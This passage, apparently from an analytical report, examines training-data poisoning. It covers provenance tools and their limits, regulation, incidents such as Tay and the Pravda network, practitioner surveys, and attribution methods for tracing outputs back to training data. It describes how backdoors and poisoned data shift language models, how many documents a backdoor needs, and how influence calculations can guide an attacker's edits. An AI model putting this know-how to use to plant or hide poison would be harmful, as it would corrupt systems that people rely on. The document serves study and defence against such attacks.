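A matching hash proves that a file's bytes have not changed since the hash was computed. With a standard method such as SHA-256, changing a single digit in a loan record gives a completely different hash, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a second file with the same hash. The check works only if the user gets the hash from somewhere the attacker does not control, because an intruder who could replace a dataset on a hub could also replace a hash on the same page.

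A digital signature proves who signed the data. The signer creates it with a secret key, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. This solves the problem of the replaced hash, as long as the user already has the right public key and no one has stolen the secret key. A signature does not prove that the signer examined the data.

A bill of materials lists the datasets, models and software that a supplier says went into a product, and their versions. McGraw describes much the same idea by comparison with the ingredients on a food can. A customer who learns that a dataset is poisoned can use the list to find the affected products. But a supplier may leave something out, by mistake or on purpose, or may not know what its own suppliers used.

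A content credential is signed metadata attached to a photograph or other media file. It can record which device or program made the file and what edits followed. The NSA's 2025 guidance points out that users cannot determine from this information alone whether the content is true. For example, a genuine photograph of a forged payslip could carry a valid credential.

These tools detect only changes made after the data is recorded. In split-view poisoning, the attacker changes an image after the maintainers have indexed it, so a hash recorded at indexing catches the change. In frontrunning, the false edit is already in the snapshot when Wikipedia publishes it, so a hash of that snapshot would match the poisoned version.

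### A poisoned dataset that passes every check

Suppose the bank buys 100,000 loan histories from a data broker, which collected 60,000 from one lender, 35,000 from a second and 5,000 from a third. A corrupt employee at the third lender has invented 200 loans to customers who supposedly work for a fictitious employer, and marked them all as repaid. The employee also printed and filled in an application form for each loan and scanned it on the lender's own machine.

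The broker combines the records, computes a hash of the whole file and signs it. It attaches a bill of materials that names the three lenders. The bank then carries out its checks:

1. The hash matches, because nobody has altered the file since the broker computed it.
2. The signature is valid, because the broker really did sign the file.
3. The bill of materials is accurate, because the records did come from those three lenders.
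4. The content credentials on the scans are valid, because the lender's scanner produced them and nobody edited them afterwards.

Every provenance record is correct, but 200 of the loans in the data were never made. The bank trains its model on this data, and the model learns to approve anyone who names a fictitious employer.

Someone could have caught the forgery beforehand only by comparing the loan records with something outside the file, such as a register of companies or the lender's bank statements. Provenance records become useful once the bank has noticed the fraud. If they show which lender supplied each loan, an investigator who finds one forged loan can start with that lender's 5,000 records instead of all 100,000. If each lender had also signed its own batch, the smallest lender could not plausibly claim that the broker had added the forged loans.

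For the same reason, these tools can only partly reduce expected loss. The bank in the first example expected to lose $200,000 a year to forged training records. If three-quarters of that loss came from records that were already false when the supplier signed them, perfect hashes and signatures could prevent at most $50,000 a year. Nobody has measured the real proportion. It is probably high for data from the open web, where strangers write the text before any developer collects it.

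### Missing licences and sources

The best evidence on whether provenance records exist for public datasets comes from the Data Provenance Initiative, a group of machine learning researchers and lawyers who trace where such datasets came from. In their first large audit, published in 2023, Shayne Longpre and co-authors examined more than 1,800 text datasets. They compared the licences shown on popular hosting sites with the terms set by the datasets' creators. The sites gave no licence for more than 70% of the datasets, and the licences they did give were wrong more than half the time.

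The group's second audit, in 2024, covered nearly 4,000 text, speech and video datasets. Fewer than a third of the datasets themselves had restrictive licences, but more than 80% of the underlying content in widely used datasets carried restrictions on commercial use. This gap can arise when someone collects material from restricted sources and releases the collection under a more permissive licence, which is the only one later users see.

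These licence audits matter for security because they test whether people preserve facts about a dataset's origin when they share it, even though a wrong licence creates a legal problem and does not make a model misbehave. A licence is one of the easier facts to preserve, and companies have a financial reason to get it right. The same datasets are therefore unlikely to have reliable records of who edited which entry and when, although the audits did not test that directly.

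### Guidance and law

The most detailed official advice is the guidance on AI data security that the NSA and its partner agencies published in May 2025. Its section on supply chains draws heavily on the work of Carlini and colleagues. The agencies ask dataset curators to publish hashes of all the raw data they refer to and to download the data again periodically to check for changes. They advise users to discard anything that fails a hash check and to sign a dataset with a quantum-resistant signature when they receive it. If the certificate of their append-only database fails a check at the start of a training run, users are advised to stop the run and audit the data.

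Where no technical check can verify the data, the agencies advise customers to consider requiring dataset and model suppliers to certify formally that their products contain no *known* compromised data. The broker in the example could have honestly certified this. The agencies also advise organisations that lack the resources to examine web-crawled data not to use them until better safeguards exist. Few organisations could examine billions of pages, so this advice, read strictly, would limit web-scale training to a handful of companies, if any.

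Later evidence undercuts one of the agencies' recommendations, which is to add clean data to outnumber the poisoned examples if those are few. Five months after the agencies' advice, Souly and colleagues found that the success of simple backdoors depends mainly on the number of poisoned examples, which extra clean data does not reduce.

The guidance is voluntary, whereas the EU's AI Act imposes legal duties. The loan model would count as high-risk because the Act lists systems that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 10 requires developers of such systems to manage the origin, collection, labelling and cleaning of their data, which must be free of errors "to the best extent possible". Article 15(5) requires measures against attempts to manipulate the training data, as the Spanish newspaper Segre's *Envenenar la IA* explains. The Act does not prescribe hashes or signatures, and a bank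 could meet Article 10's requirement for records of origin with the same documents that failed to reveal the 200 forged loans. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, these duties would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the EU has since moved to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring.

Developers of general-purpose models, including large language models, have a separate duty to publish a summary of their training content. The duty has applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. In its template, the European Commission asks developers to name the large public datasets they used and the top 10% of the web domains they scraped, ranked by the amount of content taken (smaller companies may list fewer). Developers can leave out the remaining domains. A customer could learn from the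 summary that a model was trained on Common Crawl, but not which version of a page the dataset contained or who had commented on that page.

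## Incidents and surveys of practitioners

An expired domain or an open comment box makes an attack possible but does not show that anyone has tried one. Estimates of P(attempt), the probability that somebody attempts an attack, have to come from records of real cases. Few cases are on record, and the role of poisoned data in the best-known ones is still disputed.

### Tay

In March 2016 Microsoft launched Tay, a chatbot that posted on Twitter in the voice of a young American woman. Within hours it was repeating racist and political messages and then composing its own, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. Microsoft took Tay offline and published an apology, *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016).

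The attackers changed only the messages they sent to Tay. Their intent is fairly clear, since a Microsoft spokesperson told eWeek that some users had made a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills". Neowin reported that users could tell Tay to repeat their words, and that some of the hateful tweets were produced this way. Those tweets came from a badly chosen feature, not from anything Tay had learned. Tweets that Tay composed itself may have reflected what it learned from users, but outsiders cannot tell how many did. Tay is often cited as the classic case of data poisoning, but perhaps only part of its behaviour fits that description.

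### The Pravda network

Pravda is a group of about 150 websites, unrelated to the newspaper, that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The American Sunlight Project, a US nonprofit, estimated that the group publishes 3.6 million articles a year. The websites have very few readers, and one of the English-language sites had about 955 visitors a month.

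In *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*, an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, members of the project argued that the network may be publishing for machines, a tactic they named "LLM grooming". Their evidence of intent is circumstantial, because a site with few readers might also exist to raise other sites' search rankings or to impress its funders.

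NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sites, tested ten chatbots on 15 false claims spread by a Moscow-based "news" network. It asked about each claim in three ways: neutrally, as if the claim were true, and as someone trying to produce misinformation would. The chatbots repeated the claim in 33.55% of the 450 responses, debunked it in 48.22% and gave no real answer in the rest (NewsGuard, *A well-funded Moscow-based global 'news' network has infected Western artificial intelligence tools*, 2025).

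These percentages correspond to 151 false answers. Only 56 of the 450 responses linked to a Pravda article, and some of those debunked the claim, so at least 95 false answers contained no such link. This is partly because two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. The other false answers could have come from different websites, from training, or from a chatbot accepting the premise of a loaded question. NewsGuard's *Frequently Asked Questions About Our Methodology* defends the loaded questions on the grounds that real users ask them. That is a good reason to include them in a test of chatbots, but they make it harder to measure how much the Pravda articles contributed to the false answers.

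Other audits produced very different results:

| Audit | Responses | Questions | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| NewsGuard, published March 2025 | 450 from 10 chatbots | One-third neutral, one-third assuming the claim, one-third seeking misinformation | 34% repeated the claim |
| Alyukov and colleagues, April 2025 | 416 from 4 chatbots | Yes-or-no questions | 5% supported the claim |
| NPR and NewsGuard, July 2026 | 180 from 6 chatbots | Half neutral, half assuming the claim | About 75% debunked the claim |

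Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, asked each chatbot 13 questions several times from Britain and Switzerland. Ten questions were about obscure claims, five of them taken from NewsGuard, and three were about well-known stories that had been widely debunked. Only 34 answers linked to Pravda sites, and four of those used the links to support a false claim. No answers about the well-known stories linked to Pravda sites.

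The researchers concluded that the chatbots had run into data voids, which are topics on which a search finds few reliable pages. A question about 13 Pentagon laboratories in Armenia, for example, brings up little besides the articles in which they were invented, while one about NATO troops in Ukraine brings up plenty of good reporting. A working paper by Morgan Wack, cited in NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), supports this explanation. It found that AI tools gave inaccurate information more often when questionable sources were plentiful and reliable ones scarce.

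Data voids and deliberate manipulation can occur together, however. A network that publishes millions of articles will fill many voids even if nobody targeted them. Alyukov and colleagues argue that Pravda would concentrate on niche subjects if it were exploiting voids, but mass publication would also cover those subjects with little effort.

Links to Pravda also do not show whether a model was trained on Pravda articles, because models do not cite their training data. In the April 2025 audit, Google's Gemini gave about 14 of the 21 false answers and never linked to Pravda. Its errors might have come from training, from other websites or from guesswork. The audit is good evidence that chatbots seldom retrieved Pravda articles and treated them as reliable, but weak evidence about what the models had learned in training.

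### Separating training from retrieval

Press coverage often blurred the distinction between retrieved data and training data. NewsGuard's report referred to infiltrating "retrieved data", but Meduza (2025) quoted that phrase under a headline about flooded training data. The difference matters because a company can block a website from its search results within hours but cannot undo training that quickly.

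The evidence suggests that Pravda content reaches chatbots mainly through retrieval. In the NewsGuard audit, published on 6 March 2025, one chatbot cited a Pravda article dated 20 February, and two weeks is too short for a developer to collect an article, train a model on it and release the model. The Decoder reported that Microsoft's Copilot stopped quoting Pravda sites in March 2025 and began citing the network's posts on VK, a Russian social media platform. This looks like the result of a blocked domain rather than a change in the model.

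NewsGuard's wider tests on news topics fit the same explanation. According to Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025), the share of false answers rose from 18% to 35% in a year. Chatbots gained web search during that time, but they also declined fewer questions, so search may not explain the whole increase.

A direct test would change one thing at a time:

1. Ask neutral questions with search switched on.
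2. Ask them again after removing the network's pages, and copies of them, from the search results.
3. Ask them with search switched off.
4. Train a second version of the model without the network's articles and ask it the same questions, also with search off.

Suppose a chatbot's rate of false answers is 20% with search on, 8% with Pravda pages blocked from search, 6% with search off, and 5% with search off and Pravda articles removed from the training data. Retrieved Pravda pages then account for 12 percentage points, other retrieved pages for 2, and training on Pravda articles for 1. The remaining 5 points come from other training data or guesswork. This breakdown is approximate, because search can also correct false claims learned in training. Only developers can run all four tests on commercial chatbots, and none has published such a comparison for Pravda.

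*Pravda in the pipeline* (2026), from the Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), reports that the number of English-language pages from the Pravda network in Common Crawl grew from 37 in November 2024 to about 40,000 a year later. The researchers then tested whether Llama 3.1 405B Base, an open model with no search tool, could complete an article from its opening sentence. They could not test Pravda articles this way because the model's training data end in December 2023, before the network published most of them.

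The model could reproduce, almost word for word, a January 2023 article from the Russian state broadcaster RT about supposed American laboratories in Ukraine. Common Crawl had archived that article at least 17 times. The model could not reproduce anything from another Russian operation, Doppelgänger, even though Common Crawl held nearly 10,000 pages from one of its sites. A third operation, the pro-Chinese Glassbridge, used pages that load their text with a script, so the crawler saved the pages without the text.

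If a model can reproduce an article, that shows it was trained on the text, but not that it will repeat the article's claims when a user asks about them. DFRLab's results do not support its claim that propaganda has "compromised" training data. Its comparison with the 250 documents used by Souly and colleagues is also poor, because those documents only made models produce gibberish.

Articles can also reach training data indirectly. DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found Wikipedia contributors using Pravda sites as sources. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) describes a multilingual model whose developers excluded the Pravda sites from its training data. Developers who do this may still train on the sites' claims through Wikipedia.

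The strongest evidence that state propaganda affects models through training concerns China. *State Media Control Influences Large Language Models* (Waight, Yang and colleagues, *Nature*, 2026) searched the open training corpus CulturaX for phrases from media that the Chinese state had scripted or curated. It found matches in 3.1 million Chinese-language documents, or 1.64% of the total, and in up to 24% of documents that mentioned political leaders or institutions. Commercial models could complete 3% to 10% of distinctive phrases from those media.

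The team then trained an open model, Llama-2-13b, further on state media. After only 6,400 documents, the new version gave the more pro-government answer in nearly 80% of comparisons with the original on questions about Chinese politics asked in Chinese. This controlled comparison, which the Pravda case lacks, shows that such text can shift a model, although documents added at the end of training may have more influence than the same documents scattered through a huge corpus.

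It is also doubtful whether this counts as an attack. Chinese state media wrote for Chinese readers long before chatbots existed, so their influence on models may be a side effect. The NIST taxonomy would count it as an attack only if someone published the material to change a model, and the text would be the same either way.

### Poison Fountain and Nightshade

Some people poison data openly, as a protest. In January 2026 a campaign called Poison Fountain asked website owners to link to pages of deliberately incorrect material, in the hope that AI companies' crawlers would collect it. Red Hot Cyber's *Poisoning AI Data* (2026) reported that people working in AI development had started the campaign to draw attention to the technology's weaknesses.

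Cases are usually hard to classify because the intent is unclear. This campaign's intent is clear, but its effect is unknown, and nobody appears to have shown publicly that any model learned from the pages. Its aim of making models worse in general is also hard to achieve. Halder and colleagues found that such damage depends on the poison rate, so volunteers would need to supply a noticeable fraction of a very large corpus and get it past the filters. Because the campaign was announced publicly, developers can also look for the pages and exclude them.

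Nightshade, a tool that Shawn Shan, Ben Zhao and co-authors at the University of Chicago released in 2024, lets artists make small changes to their images so that an image generator trained on them will, for example, draw a cat when a user asks for a dog. In the researchers' experiments, fewer than 100 altered images could corrupt the response to one prompt. A generator may have relatively few training images for any one subject, so an attacker needs far fewer altered images than the size of the whole dataset would suggest.

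Artists who use Nightshade mainly want to discourage companies from training on their work without permission. If a company keeps images altered with Nightshade out of its training set, the tool has succeeded without poisoning any model. Estimating the number of damaged models from the number of altered images online would therefore give too high a figure. Even an accurate count of damaged models would not include the burden on developers of avoiding the images.

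### What incident collections count

The AI Incident Database is one of two public collections that might show how often attackers poison data. It gathers reports of harm and near-harm, mostly from the press, and groups reports about the same event into one incident. Tay is Incident 6, with 28 reports, and the Pravda network is Incident 968, with 27, so counting reports instead of incidents would give these two famous cases a lot of weight. The database does not require proof of a technical cause, and its titles routinely use the word "allegedly".

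The other collection is ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems maintained by MITRE, a nonprofit that does research for the US government. The October 2025 release contained 33 case studies, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). At least three of them (9%) concern poisoned data: Tay, a flood of altered malware samples on the scanning service VirusTotal in 2020, and the split-view attack of Carlini and colleagues. EC-Council's *What Is MITRE ATLAS?* put the total at 68 case studies in August 2026.

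The 9% is a share of published case studies, and many of those are not crimes. Carlini and colleagues demonstrated their attack without harming anyone. In another entry, PoisonGPT, researchers uploaded an altered model to Hugging Face under a name resembling a real developer's. The site disabled the page after they disclosed the exercise, according to PromptRiskDB, which reproduces the entry. The researchers edited the model's weights directly, so despite its name the case does not involve poisoned training data.

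Security companies also contribute cases based on their own research. Trend Micro announced one in 2025 as a milestone, noting that MITRE had accepted only 31 since 2020. That is about six cases a year, far too few to estimate how often attacks happen, and contributors have reason to submit novel attacks rather than common ones.

Since October 2025, ATLAS has also marked each technique as feasible, demonstrated or realised. A feasible technique has worked in research, a demonstrated one has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and a realised one has been used by a hostile actor in a real incident. These labels help separate laboratory results from real attacks, but a single incident is enough for the highest label.

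A count of cases also does not measure losses. A MITRE fact sheet describes an attack on a foreign tax authority's facial recognition system that caused losses of more than $77 million. The attackers deceived the system with false inputs, without altering its training data. One such case could cause greater losses than all the poisoning cases in the collection combined.

### What practitioners say

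Surveys can reach companies that would never publish an incident. In 2020 Ram Shankar Siva Kumar and co-authors interviewed people at 28 organisations about attacks on machine learning. Poisoning worried the interviewees most. *Challenges in Deploying Machine Learning* (2020) reports, in its summary of the interviews, that the organisations also lacked the tools to detect or respond to such attacks. Because the interviewees could not have detected poisoning, their answers measure concern and are a poor guide to how common it was.

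Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, asked 139 practitioners whether anyone had ever circumvented their AI systems. Twenty-four (17.3%) said yes, and the researchers asked them to describe what had happened:

| Description | Respondents |
|---|---|
| Poisoned training data | 2 |
| Inputs that misled a model | 3 |
| Data breach | 6 |
| Other ordinary attacks, such as stolen computing power | 4 |
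| No description, or one too vague to classify | 9 |

Two of the 139 people in the sample (1.4%) reported poisoning. One wrote only that someone had retrained systems to give false outputs. The other described in detail how workers who labelled training data at a partner company feared that automation would replace them and stalled or sabotaged the work. Attacks by annotators are rarely reported outside experiments. Even if the sample were random, two cases would be compatible with a true rate from about 0.2% to 5%.

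The researchers recruited through their own contacts and online communities, so the sample was not random. Some people declined because they felt they knew too little, and one refused because of confidentiality. Several respondents may also have described accidents rather than attacks. Two of the three who reported misleading inputs were writing about self-driving cars and doubted that anyone had intended the errors. Another respondent described something like poisoning, but the cause was a badly configured filter that had let one family of malware dominate the training data.

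Poisoning makes up 2 of 15 incidents, or 13%, excluding the nine vague answers. Adding the six data breaches raises data's share to 53%, and adding the misleading inputs raises it to 73%. McGraw's 60% lies within that range, but these are shares of a few remembered incidents, and the losses from each are unknown. Grosse and colleagues also assumed that the breaches were probably unrelated to machine learning. If so, most of them belong in an estimate of a company's general security risk instead.

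Before mentioning any particular attack, the researchers also asked respondents an open question about their most pressing security challenges. Data came up most, with 52 mentions, ahead of ordinary security with 35. Poisoning came up seven times, so practitioners evidently worry about data, but mostly not about somebody altering it. Many of the answers about data were little more than "data security" or "data leak", which could refer to theft, privacy law or poor quality.

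Practitioners who considered poisoning irrelevant usually said that outsiders could not reach their training data. This is sensible for a hospital that trains on its own clinical studies, although employees and contractors could still poison the data. The argument would not apply to a company that builds on a language model trained on the public web.

Grosse and co-authors later surveyed 271 practitioners for *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security*, this time asking what access an attacker would have to their systems. All six attacks they considered were possible in practice, but researchers often assumed that attackers had more access or information than they would have in a real company. The larger survey therefore gives a better idea of the probability of entry, P(entry), than of how many attacks occur.

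### Surveys that report high rates

Some commercial surveys give far higher figures. In 2025 IO, which sells security compliance software, reported that 26% of roughly 3,000 security managers in Britain and the United States had experienced data poisoning in the past year. That is about 19 times the rate in the 2022 survey, which did not restrict its question to a particular period. *Data poisoning*, published in August 2026 by Vectra AI, another security vendor, states that none of the surveys Vectra AI checked gives a figure for the incidence of poisoning. Vectra AI either missed IO's survey or did not accept its figure as a measure of incidence.

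Attacks may well have become more common between the surveys, and the respondents had different jobs. But survey responses also depend on what a security manager could have observed. A manager who runs a spam filter might see a burst of false reports meant to retrain it, while one whose company uses a vendor's language model normally cannot see the training data and would know only that the model had given a strange answer. To attribute that answer to poisoning, the manager would need the altered records and some reason to think that someone had altered them deliberately.

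A small rate of misunderstanding can produce a large figure when the true rate is low. Suppose that 2% of companies have suffered poisoning and all of them say so. If a quarter of the others mistake faulty data or a misled chatbot for poisoning, the share reporting an attack will be

0.02 + 0.98 × 0.25 = 26.5%

More than 90% of the attack reports would then be mistaken. Grosse and colleagues guarded against uninformed answers by including an invented threat, in which training data delete a model that does not yet exist. Respondents rated it less relevant than the real attacks, but some still reported high concern about it. A survey of incidents could include a fictitious attack for the same purpose and ask everyone who reports poisoning how they discovered it.

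### How many attacks go unseen

Undetected and unreported attacks may be a larger source of error. A backdoor has no effect until its trigger appears, and a model that wrongly approves a loan leaves the same record whether the cause is poisoning or poor training. A company that finds an attack and announces it risks embarrassment, lawsuits and imitators. In 2024, MITRE set up a system for sharing incidents confidentially with 15 organisations, including Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and Citigroup (MITRE, 2024). This should give members better information, but the public will see only what they agree to release.

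The number of publicly known attacks is the product

known attacks = true attacks × P(detected) × P(disclosed, if detected)

Suppose that the public knows of four poisoning attacks on companies in a given year. The true number depends on two probabilities that nobody has measured:

| Detected | Disclosed, if detected | Publicly known | True attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 20% | 10% | 40 |
| 20% | 10% | 2% | 200 |
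| 5% | 10% | 0.5% | 800 |

Chance widens the range further. Four observed cases are consistent with an expected number between about 1.1 and 10.2, the usual 95% interval. The true number of attacks could therefore be anywhere from 11 (1.1/0.1) to about 2,000 (10.2/0.005). If one of the four known cases was an accident, both ends would be lower.

If poisoning is harder to detect than other attacks, its share of known attacks understates its true share. Other attacks can be easier to detect, since stolen files often turn up for sale and a service that stops working is noticed at once. Suppose the public knows of 4 poisonings and 60 other attacks on machine learning systems, so that poisoning makes up about 6% of known attacks. If 10% of each kind become known, the true numbers are 40 and 600, and poisoning's share is still about 6%. If only 0.5% of poisonings become known, while 10% of other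 attacks still do, there are 800 poisonings among 1,400 attacks, or 57%.

Incident records are even less informative about an attack that nobody has yet seen. If researchers followed 1,000 companies for a year and found no cases, they could rule out an annual rate above roughly 0.3% with 95% confidence, provided they could detect every case. If they could detect only 5% of cases, they could rule out only rates above about 6%. Both limits assume that the next year will resemble the last. Attackers have more to gain now that companies let AI agents send email and make payments, and published experiments have made it easier for them to judge how much poisoned data they need. An attacker may also have already planted a backdoor in a model that thousands of companies use, and it would not appear in any incident count until someone supplied the trigger.

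## Tracing a model's behaviour to its training data

A developer who has kept the training data can investigate which examples caused a bad output. The most direct test, called leave-one-out retraining, is to delete an example, retrain the model in the same way, and see whether the output changes. Retraining a large model once per example would take too much compute, so many training data attribution methods approximate the result. Even exact leave-one-out retraining can give a misleading answer.

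### Why removing one example may show nothing

Suppose the bank uses a nearest-neighbour classifier, which predicts for each applicant the outcome recorded for the most similar past borrower. Its training data contain two identical records of a borrower who defaulted, both wrongly labelled "repaid". The next most similar record is a correctly labelled default. When a matching applicant arrives, the model approves the loan. If the bank deletes only one of the wrong records, the other is still the closest match and the model still approves the loan. If the bank deletes both, the model rejects the application. Each wrong record therefore has a leave-one-out score of zero, although together they cause the error.

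A backdoor can behave the same way. In Souly and colleagues' experiments, 250 documents were enough to plant a backdoor and 100 were not. If the minimum were 200, deleting any one of the 250 would leave the backdoor working, so every document would score zero. If the attacker had planted exactly 200, deleting any one would disable the backdoor, so each document would get full credit for it. Real backdoors probably weaken more gradually, but one document's effect would be tiny compared with the random variation between training runs that Hu and colleagues found.

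Deleting groups of examples and retraining after each deletion would solve the problem, but there are too many groups to try. A set of 100,000 loan records contains about five billion pairs, and far more groups of three or more. The Shapley value, which averages an example's contribution over groups of every size, would split the blame equally between the two wrong records, but computing it exactly takes even more retraining.

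### Influence functions

Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, replaced the retraining with a calculation from robust statistics. It uses the same picture of a ball at the bottom of a bowl that describes how poison shifts a model's parameters. The calculation has three parts:

1. The loss gradient of the training example, g_train, describes how the model's loss on that example would respond to a small change in each parameter. It measures how hard the example pushes on the parameters.
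2. The inverse of the curvature, H⁻¹, converts that push into a shift of the parameters.
3. The loss gradient of the test output, g_test, converts the shift into a change in the model's loss on the output under investigation.

Giving one example a little extra weight ε has the same effect as adding a little poison, so the parameters shift by

Δ = −εH⁻¹g_train

Deleting one of n examples amounts to giving it an extra weight of −1/n. The estimated effect on the output is then

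change in loss ≈ (1/n) × g_testᵀH⁻¹g_train

A positive result means that deleting the example would make the output less likely, so the example supported it.

The mean of a list of numbers provides a simple check of the formula. The mean minimises the average of ½(z − θ)², which has a curvature of 1. With 99 genuine zeros and one forged value of 1,000, the mean is 10 and the forged value's gradient is 10 − 1,000 = −990. By the formula, deleting the forged value changes the mean by −990/100 = −9.9, compared with a true change of −10.

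The estimates are worse for large groups. If half of the 100 values are forged, the mean is 500 and the estimated effect of deleting one forged value is (500 − 1,000)/100 = −5. The 50 estimates add up to −250, but deleting all the forged values would change the mean by −500. Adding up individual scores therefore works well only when poison is a small share of the data that determine a parameter. A backdoor may resemble the half-forged list, because almost all the text that contains a rare trigger is poisoned.

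The curvature matrix has an entry for every pair of parameters, so for a model with a billion parameters it has 10¹⁸ entries. Koh and Liang avoided storing the matrix by computing only its effect on one gradient at a time.

"Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions" tests the method on a model that predicts whether diabetic patients will be readmitted to hospital. The experiment removed 20 of the 24 children from the training data, leaving three who had been readmitted and one who had not. The model then misjudged many of the children in the test set. When influence scores were calculated for one of these errors, each of the four remaining training children was 30 to 40 times as influential as the next most influential patient.

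Attackers can also use the same calculation to find which training example to alter and how. Koh and Liang used it against an image classifier that distinguished dogs from fish. For 57% of the 591 test images that the model had classified correctly, an invisible change to one of the 1,800 training images reversed the answer.

### Where deep networks break the assumptions

The derivation assumes that the loss is smooth and has a single lowest point, and that training has reached it. Logistic regression, a simple statistical classifier, can meet these conditions, and Koh and Liang's estimates for it closely matched the results of real retraining. They also found a correlation of 0.86 between estimates and retraining results for a neural network that had not finished training. But that network had only 2,616 parameters, and they retrained it from its existing weights rather than from scratch.

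Large networks have many low points, and developers often stop training before reaching one. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, divided the resulting mismatch with retraining into five parts. Three of them caused most of it:

- A network retrained from scratch may settle at a different low point, whereas the formula considers only the neighbourhood of the current one.
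- Practical versions of the formula add a term that keeps the calculation stable, and this term also holds the parameters near their current values.
- If the original training stopped early, further training improves the model in ways that have nothing to do with the deleted example.

The other two are approximation errors, which come from treating a curved response as a straight line and from solving the equations inexactly. For most networks, these were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues concluded that influence functions give fairly accurate estimates of a different quantity, which is how the trained model would change if it lost the example but had to keep its predictions close to their current values. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) likewise interprets the scores as a response to giving a sentence more weight, not as a direct prediction of retraining without it.

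This is good enough for choosing which records to inspect, but it is weaker support for an accusation. If the bank blames a supplier, it will want to claim that a model retrained without that supplier's records would have rejected the fraudulent applications.

### Retrained subsets, projected gradients and text matching

Datamodels (Ilyas et al., 2022) also involve retraining, but on random subsets of the data. Researchers train a model on each subset and record how strongly it produces the output in question. They then fit a score to every training example so that the scores in each subset add up to the recorded strength.

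This method gives both wrong loan records a positive score. Suppose each subset contains a random half of the data. The model always makes the error when a given wrong record is present, and still makes it half the time when that record is absent, because the other may be present. Including either record therefore raises the chance of error from 50% to 100%, so each gets a score of about 0.5.

Datamodels can still miss a backdoor if the subsets are the wrong size. A random half of the data would contain about 125 of the 250 poisoned documents, and almost never more than 150. If the backdoor needs 200 of them to work, it would fail in practically every subset, and all the documents would again score about zero.

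The method also takes an enormous amount of computation. According to *TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023), accurate scores may take tens or even hundreds of thousands of training runs. Their method, also called TRAK, approximates the neural network with a form of logistic regression, for which a good influence formula already exists. It computes a gradient for every training example and uses a random projection to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers. It then applies the formula to these lists and averages the results over a few trained models.

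Park and colleagues judged attribution methods by how well they predicted the effect of changing the training set. They trained models on random subsets, added up the scores of the examples in each subset, and checked whether the totals ranked the subsets in the same order as the models' actual outputs did. On an image task and a language task, TRAK could match datamodels at 100 to 1,000 times the speed. The test assumes that the effects of examples add up, so it is of little use for judging how well a method traces attacks that work only when enough poisoned examples are present.

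Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built OLMoTrace for the Allen Institute for AI's OLMo models, whose training data are public. It searches the training text, without using the model's parameters, for the longest passages in an answer that also occur there word for word. It keeps the most distinctive passages and shows up to ten documents for each. To look up phrases quickly, it sorts every position in the data by the text that follows, much as a dictionary sorts words. Searching 4.6 trillion tokens took about 4.5 seconds per answer.

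| Method | Extra training | Meaning of a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | One run per example | Deleting this example alone would weaken the output |
| Influence functions | None | Giving the example more weight would strengthen the output |
| Datamodels | Thousands of runs or more | The output is stronger in random subsets that include the example |
| TRAK | A few runs | The output depends on the example in a simplified version of the model |
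| OLMoTrace | None | The document shares distinctive wording with the output |

Liu and colleagues warn that a match is not evidence that a document caused the output. A common phrase may appear in thousands of documents, and a model can also learn something from text that it never repeats. Small changes of wording also disrupt the search. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on program code with renamed variables. On passages longer than 15 tokens, OLMoTrace ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did, because each new name broke up the matching text.

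### Accuracy tests on language models

To test attribution properly, researchers need to know which data taught the model a given pattern or fact. In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) identified this data by removing every sentence they could find that contained a certain grammatical pattern or supported a certain fact. They trained one model on the full corpus and another on what was left, and kept only the test questions that only the first model got right. They then checked how many of the ten training sentences with the highest influence scores came from the removed set.

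The models were small, in the style of GPT-2, and trained on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens. For the largest, the best of three influence methods had these results:

- For sentences such as "There are few cars", up to 86% of the top ten contained the pattern.
- For two other patterns, one involving questions and the other words such as "anymore", the best result was 51%.
- For words such as "himself", it was 30%. An ordinary keyword search scored 100%.
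- For facts, such as Warsaw being the capital of Poland, at most 35% of the top ten mentioned both parts of the fact. In a separate model trained on Wikipedia, the figure was 26%.

These figures come from comparing a sentence's influence on the right answer with its influence on a matching wrong one. An investigator could often make the same comparison. The bank, for example, knows both the approval its model gave and the rejection it should have given.

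A low score does not always mean that the method failed. In the Wikipedia model, 66% of the sentences that one influence method ranked in its top ten mentioned only one part of the fact. Sindlinger and colleagues had removed many such sentences along with the direct statements, so some of them may have been real causes. Models also learn facts from scattered evidence. Removing the supporting sentences only lowered the Wikipedia model's accuracy on well-supported facts from 20.5% to 17.3%.

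Tracing facts was also difficult in earlier tests on larger models. Ruis and co-authors, cited by Sindlinger and colleagues, tested models with 7 billion and 35 billion parameters and found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential in only 30% to 55% of cases. *DATE-LM* (Jiao, Pan and colleagues, 2025) compared attribution methods on choosing training data, filtering out toxic or biased text, and tracing facts. No method was best at all three, and simpler techniques were sometimes competitive.

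Real facts appear in many documents, so it is hard to say which one a model's answer came from. *DataDignity* (2026) avoids this problem by training existing chatbots further on invented articles and then asking the chatbots about them. The attribution method has to find the article behind each answer among similar decoys. This tests whether a method can find the document that supports an answer, but not whether the answer would change if that document were removed from the training data.

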